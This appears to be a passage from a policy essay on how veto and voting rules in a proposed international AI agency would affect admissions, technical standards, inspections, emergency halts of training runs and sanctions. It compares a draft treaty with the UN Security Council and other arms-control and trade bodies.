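A founding veto over admission reassures a founder that rivals cannot fill the agency with their friends. It also lets founders trade admissions for favors, as the Cold War powers did in the UN until 1955. An applicant has no vote and stays out unless the members agree to admit it, so a founder that is quarrelling with it can keep it out. Shutting a country out of an AI agency could be especially harmful, because developers might move there to escape the rules.

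Taiwan is the hardest case, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China would veto its membership. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept the rules and inspections without joining, as it already does for nuclear material.

Technical standards include limits on the size of training runs and lists of approved methods. A veto protects a founder from standards designed to hurt its industry, but it may also leave the standards out of date. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which governments coordinate controls on exports of arms and sensitive technology, works by consensus. Wasil and colleagues report that some governments have accused Russia of blocking updates to the Arrangement's control lists.

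If a treaty limited the computing used to train an AI model, a veto on tightening the limit would loosen it in practice, because developers keep finding ways to get better models from the same amount of computing. If their methods became three times as efficient every year, then after two years a training run just under the limit would produce a model that would have needed nine times as much computing at the start. The treaty could avoid this by lowering the limit automatically each year unless members voted to keep it unchanged.

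Requiring members to abstain from votes on their own disputes is of little use in setting standards, because standards affect every member with an AI industry. A supermajority vote makes more sense, perhaps with standards taking effect later for members that object.

### Inspection and findings of breach

Governments want a veto over inspections to protect military and commercial secrets. The United States rejected a proposed method of checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention partly for these reasons, according to Wasil and colleagues. But granting this veto would seriously weaken an agency, since without inspections it may lack the evidence it needs for anything else.

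Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections of suspected sites on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its voting rule. Under the convention, an inspection that a member requests goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council, or 31 members, vote within 12 hours to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the vote. Under the draft AI treaty, an inspection goes ahead only if every council member approves, including the accused if it sits on the council.

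The chemical weapons rule is better in principle, but no state is known to have used it since the convention took effect in 1997. A state that accuses another may have to reveal what its spies have found, and may fear that the other will request an inspection in return. Regular inspections that require no accusation or vote are therefore probably more valuable. The draft treaty also provides for these, with inspectors stationed at large declared data centers.

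A finding that a member has broken the rules turns opinion against that member, which was Stalin's main worry at Yalta. A veto over findings would spare a founding member this embarrassment, but other governments would then have to rely on their own intelligence and might reach different conclusions. The IAEA's board makes such findings by majority vote. Requiring members to abstain from votes on accusations against them is easy to justify at this stage, because a finding does not by itself force the accused to do anything.

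The World Trade Organization tried to solve this problem by reversing the default. Before 1995, a government that lost a trade case could block the ruling. Since then, a ruling has taken effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. But members still appointed the appeal judges by consensus, and the United States began to block appointments in 2017. By December 2019, too few judges remained to hear appeals, so a losing government could stall a ruling by appealing it.

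An AI agency could have the same weakness. In the draft treaty, the United States and China must agree on the Director-General, who serves for four years. If they could not agree on a successor, the agency might have nobody with the authority to tighten limits in an emergency.

### Permission to build and orders to stop

A veto normally favors whatever happens when an organization does nothing. If developers are free to train a model until the agency orders them to stop, a veto over that order lets them continue. If they need the agency's permission to start, a veto stops them.

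Suppose five founders each have a veto, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of voting yes. All five vote yes only 33 percent of the time, since 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. If training runs need the agency's permission to begin, this rule makes the agency very cautious, because about two-thirds of runs never start. If the founders vote instead on orders to stop dangerous runs, the same rule makes the agency very permissive, because about two-thirds of those runs continue.

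The draft treaty contains both kinds of veto. Either government's inspectors can refuse to let a run begin, for any reason. But if the technical body orders a pause after a run has started, either government can veto the pause. The United States could therefore prevent China from starting a run and also keep a dangerous American run going. A pause that lasted until both governments agreed to lift it would fit the treaty's purpose better.

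It would be hard to persuade the country leading in AI to accept a veto over permission for large training runs, because a rival could use it to catch up. The United States and China might also refuse each other's requests in retaliation, or trade approvals. Members may accept this risk if they believe that most large runs are dangerous, but if they think most are safe, they could expect vetoes to block many new medicines and other benefits.

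A founding veto over emergency halts reassures a government that rivals cannot shut down its program, but it could also let a disaster happen. The government whose company faces the halt has the most to lose from it, so it should not have a vote on the first order. The agency should also be able to issue that order without waiting for a meeting. Suppose a needless 30-day halt does 1 unit of harm, and failing to stop a dangerous run does 1,000. A halt is then worthwhile if the chance of danger is above one in a thousand.

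The Director-General's power to tighten limits for 30 days follows this reasoning. The draft does not make clear whether a government could veto such a change before the 30 days are over. If it could, the power would have little effect. A fixed limit on renewals would protect developers against a Director-General who ordered one halt after another. The members would also have to choose whether a halt lapses by default after 30 days, which favors the developer, or continues, which favors caution.

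### Sanctions and amendments

The United States and China would probably insist on a veto over sanctions, as the Soviet Union did in 1945. The other members would lose less from this than it seems, because few governments would be willing to cut off trade with either country on an agency's orders, and those that were willing could still impose their own sanctions if the agency did not act. The veto would do more harm if a founder used it to protect a smaller country that housed secret data centers for the founder's companies. Letting founders veto only sanctions against themselves would prevent this.

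The draft treaty goes much further than sanctions. Any party with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centers. It needs no vote, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. The council reviews the action afterwards, but a council member could presumably block a finding that its own action was wrong. A veto would therefore protect the United States and China from the council, but each could still take Protective Actions against the other. Article 51 of the UN Charter similarly lets states defend themselves against armed attack without a Security Council vote.

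Amendments raise the problem that Evatt called a "veto in perpetuity". A veto assures the founders that nobody can change their obligations without their consent, but it can also preserve their privileges long after other countries have caught up. Under the draft treaty, amendments take effect as soon as the Executive Council agrees, so the other parties must accept them or leave. If the council cannot agree, the old text stays in force. All parties could attend a review conference every three years, but the conference could not change the treaty.

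The founders' vetoes could instead expire by default after ten years unless two-thirds of the members voted to renew them.

### A hidden training run

Suppose an AI agency has a board of 15 members, five of them founders, and a whistleblower accuses one founder of hiding an illegal training run in an undeclared data center. Ten members want to inspect the site. The accused founder, an allied founder and three other members oppose the inspection. Each voting rule leads to a different result.

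With a full veto, the accused founder can block the inspection alone, despite a majority of ten to five in favor. If the rules exempted procedural matters from the veto, the founder could also try a double veto, first to have the inspection classed as substantive and then to block it.

With own-dispute abstention, the accused founder cannot vote, and the count is ten to four. But the allied founder still has a veto, so the inspection fails again unless the ally chooses to abstain. Even then, if the agency copied the Yalta formula, the accused founder would regain its vote when the board considered sanctions.

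With a two-thirds majority and no vetoes, the inspection needs ten votes and gets exactly ten. The accused could stop it by winning over just one of those ten members, perhaps with a loan or a trade deal. A three-quarters rule would require twelve votes, so the inspection would fail.

With a reversed default, inspectors arrive within a day unless the board votes to cancel the visit. If canceling takes nine votes and the accused and its friends have only five, they cannot stop the inspection, even with vetoes. But if founders could also veto a cancellation, one hostile founder could force a baseless inspection that every other member opposed. The chemical weapons rule avoids this because it gives nobody a veto and excludes the accuser from the vote.

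No voting rule can force an accused state to admit inspectors. If it refuses, the others will know that it broke its promise to do so, even if they cannot be certain whether it trained an illegal model. They could respond by withholding chips or resuming their own research.

The accusation may also be false. The agency might check on members in 100 cases, five of which involve a hidden run. If its monitoring detects four of the five but also raises a false alarm in one of every ten honest cases, it will produce four correct accusations and nine or ten false ones. Such evidence would justify an automatic inspection but not automatic sanctions.

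The same accusation would be handled differently under the draft treaty, because its council begins with only two members. If China accused the United States, the Americans would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain themselves within five days. They could then refuse an inspection, because a supermajority of two members requires both votes. Making members abstain from votes on their own disputes would not help, because China would then be both accuser and sole judge. A fair decision would require more members on the council, or an independent technical body with the power to order inspections itself.

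### Vetoes for the United States and China

The best argument for giving both the United States and China a veto is that the agency would achieve little if either country stayed out. Most frontier AI development takes place in these two countries. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Each government also has a good alternative to joining, since it can keep developing AI and negotiate directly with the other. In the United States, a treaty would again need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

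A veto would also make decisions easier to carry out. An order that both governments supported would have the backing of the two largest AI industries, and other countries would find it hard to ignore. According to the draft treaty, keeping the number of decision-makers small also makes the rules quicker to change.

The main argument against these vetoes is that they would shield most of what the agency was created to control. The Security Council can do much useful work without acting against a permanent member, because many wars do not involve one. An AI agency that could not act against the United States or China would mainly supervise countries that are behind in AI. The draft treaty's routine monitoring reduces this problem, but either government could still block decisions based on that monitoring.

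Two-party agreements are also easy to paralyse. The commission that oversaw New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, worked by consensus. Wasil and colleagues recount that Russia stopped attending the commission's meetings after October 2021 and halted inspections in August 2022. The United States could protest and withhold its own cooperation, but it could not outvote Russia.

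How badly the United States and China each need a veto depends on who else is on the board. If the board represented the UN's whole membership, the United States could often be outvoted. If it represented mainly countries with advanced AI and chip industries, American allies would hold many of the seats, and China would have more reason to fear being outvoted. A balanced board with a supermajority rule could make a veto less necessary for both.

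Together these arguments favor narrow vetoes. The United States and China have a strong claim to a veto over sanctions against themselves and over new obligations, which nobody could easily force on them. Their claim is much weaker for inspections, findings of breach and short emergency halts, which the agency would need most when one of the two was under suspicion. But either government might refuse to join on those terms, and the others would then have to decide whether it was bluffing.

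### Where the comparison with 1945 breaks down

An AI agency would have less time to act than the Security Council does. The deadlines in the draft treaty are short by diplomatic standards, but an accused government would still have up to five days to explain itself and another day to admit inspectors after the council had agreed. A developer could copy a finished model to another country in much less time. Delay is also dangerous in a war, but a government that can withdraw an army may be unable to recover every copy of a model.

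Private companies build most advanced AI, whereas in 1945 governments controlled the armies that the Security Council was supposed to restrain. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, notes that a Stanford survey counted dozens of significant models in 2022 and that industry released all but three of them. A government may therefore not know, or may claim not to know, that one of its companies has broken the rules. Private development also complicates the rule that a party to a dispute must abstain from voting on it. If the agency accuses a company in California, the United States could argue that it is not a party to the dispute and may vote. The treaty would need to treat a government as a party whenever the case involved a company or data center under its jurisdiction.

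Verification is also much harder. Everyone knew that Soviet tanks were in Budapest in 1956, and the argument was over what to do. Governments might not even agree that a hidden training run had taken place. The draft treaty covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors could find a huge data center more easily than many small clusters working together. Checking how people are using an existing model is harder still. In August 2025, more than a year ago, Scher and colleagues thought this mattered less because the models of the time did not seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence very much.

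Finally, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on the veto while fighting a common enemy, and they wanted to protect their military cooperation. The United States and China have no such alliance. This may matter less than it seems, since the wartime alliance broke down soon after 1945 and the Charter's voting rules survived it. The United States and the Soviet Union also reached agreements on nuclear weapons as rivals, when both feared a nuclear war. The draft treaty depends on a similar fear of AI, and its drafters concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.
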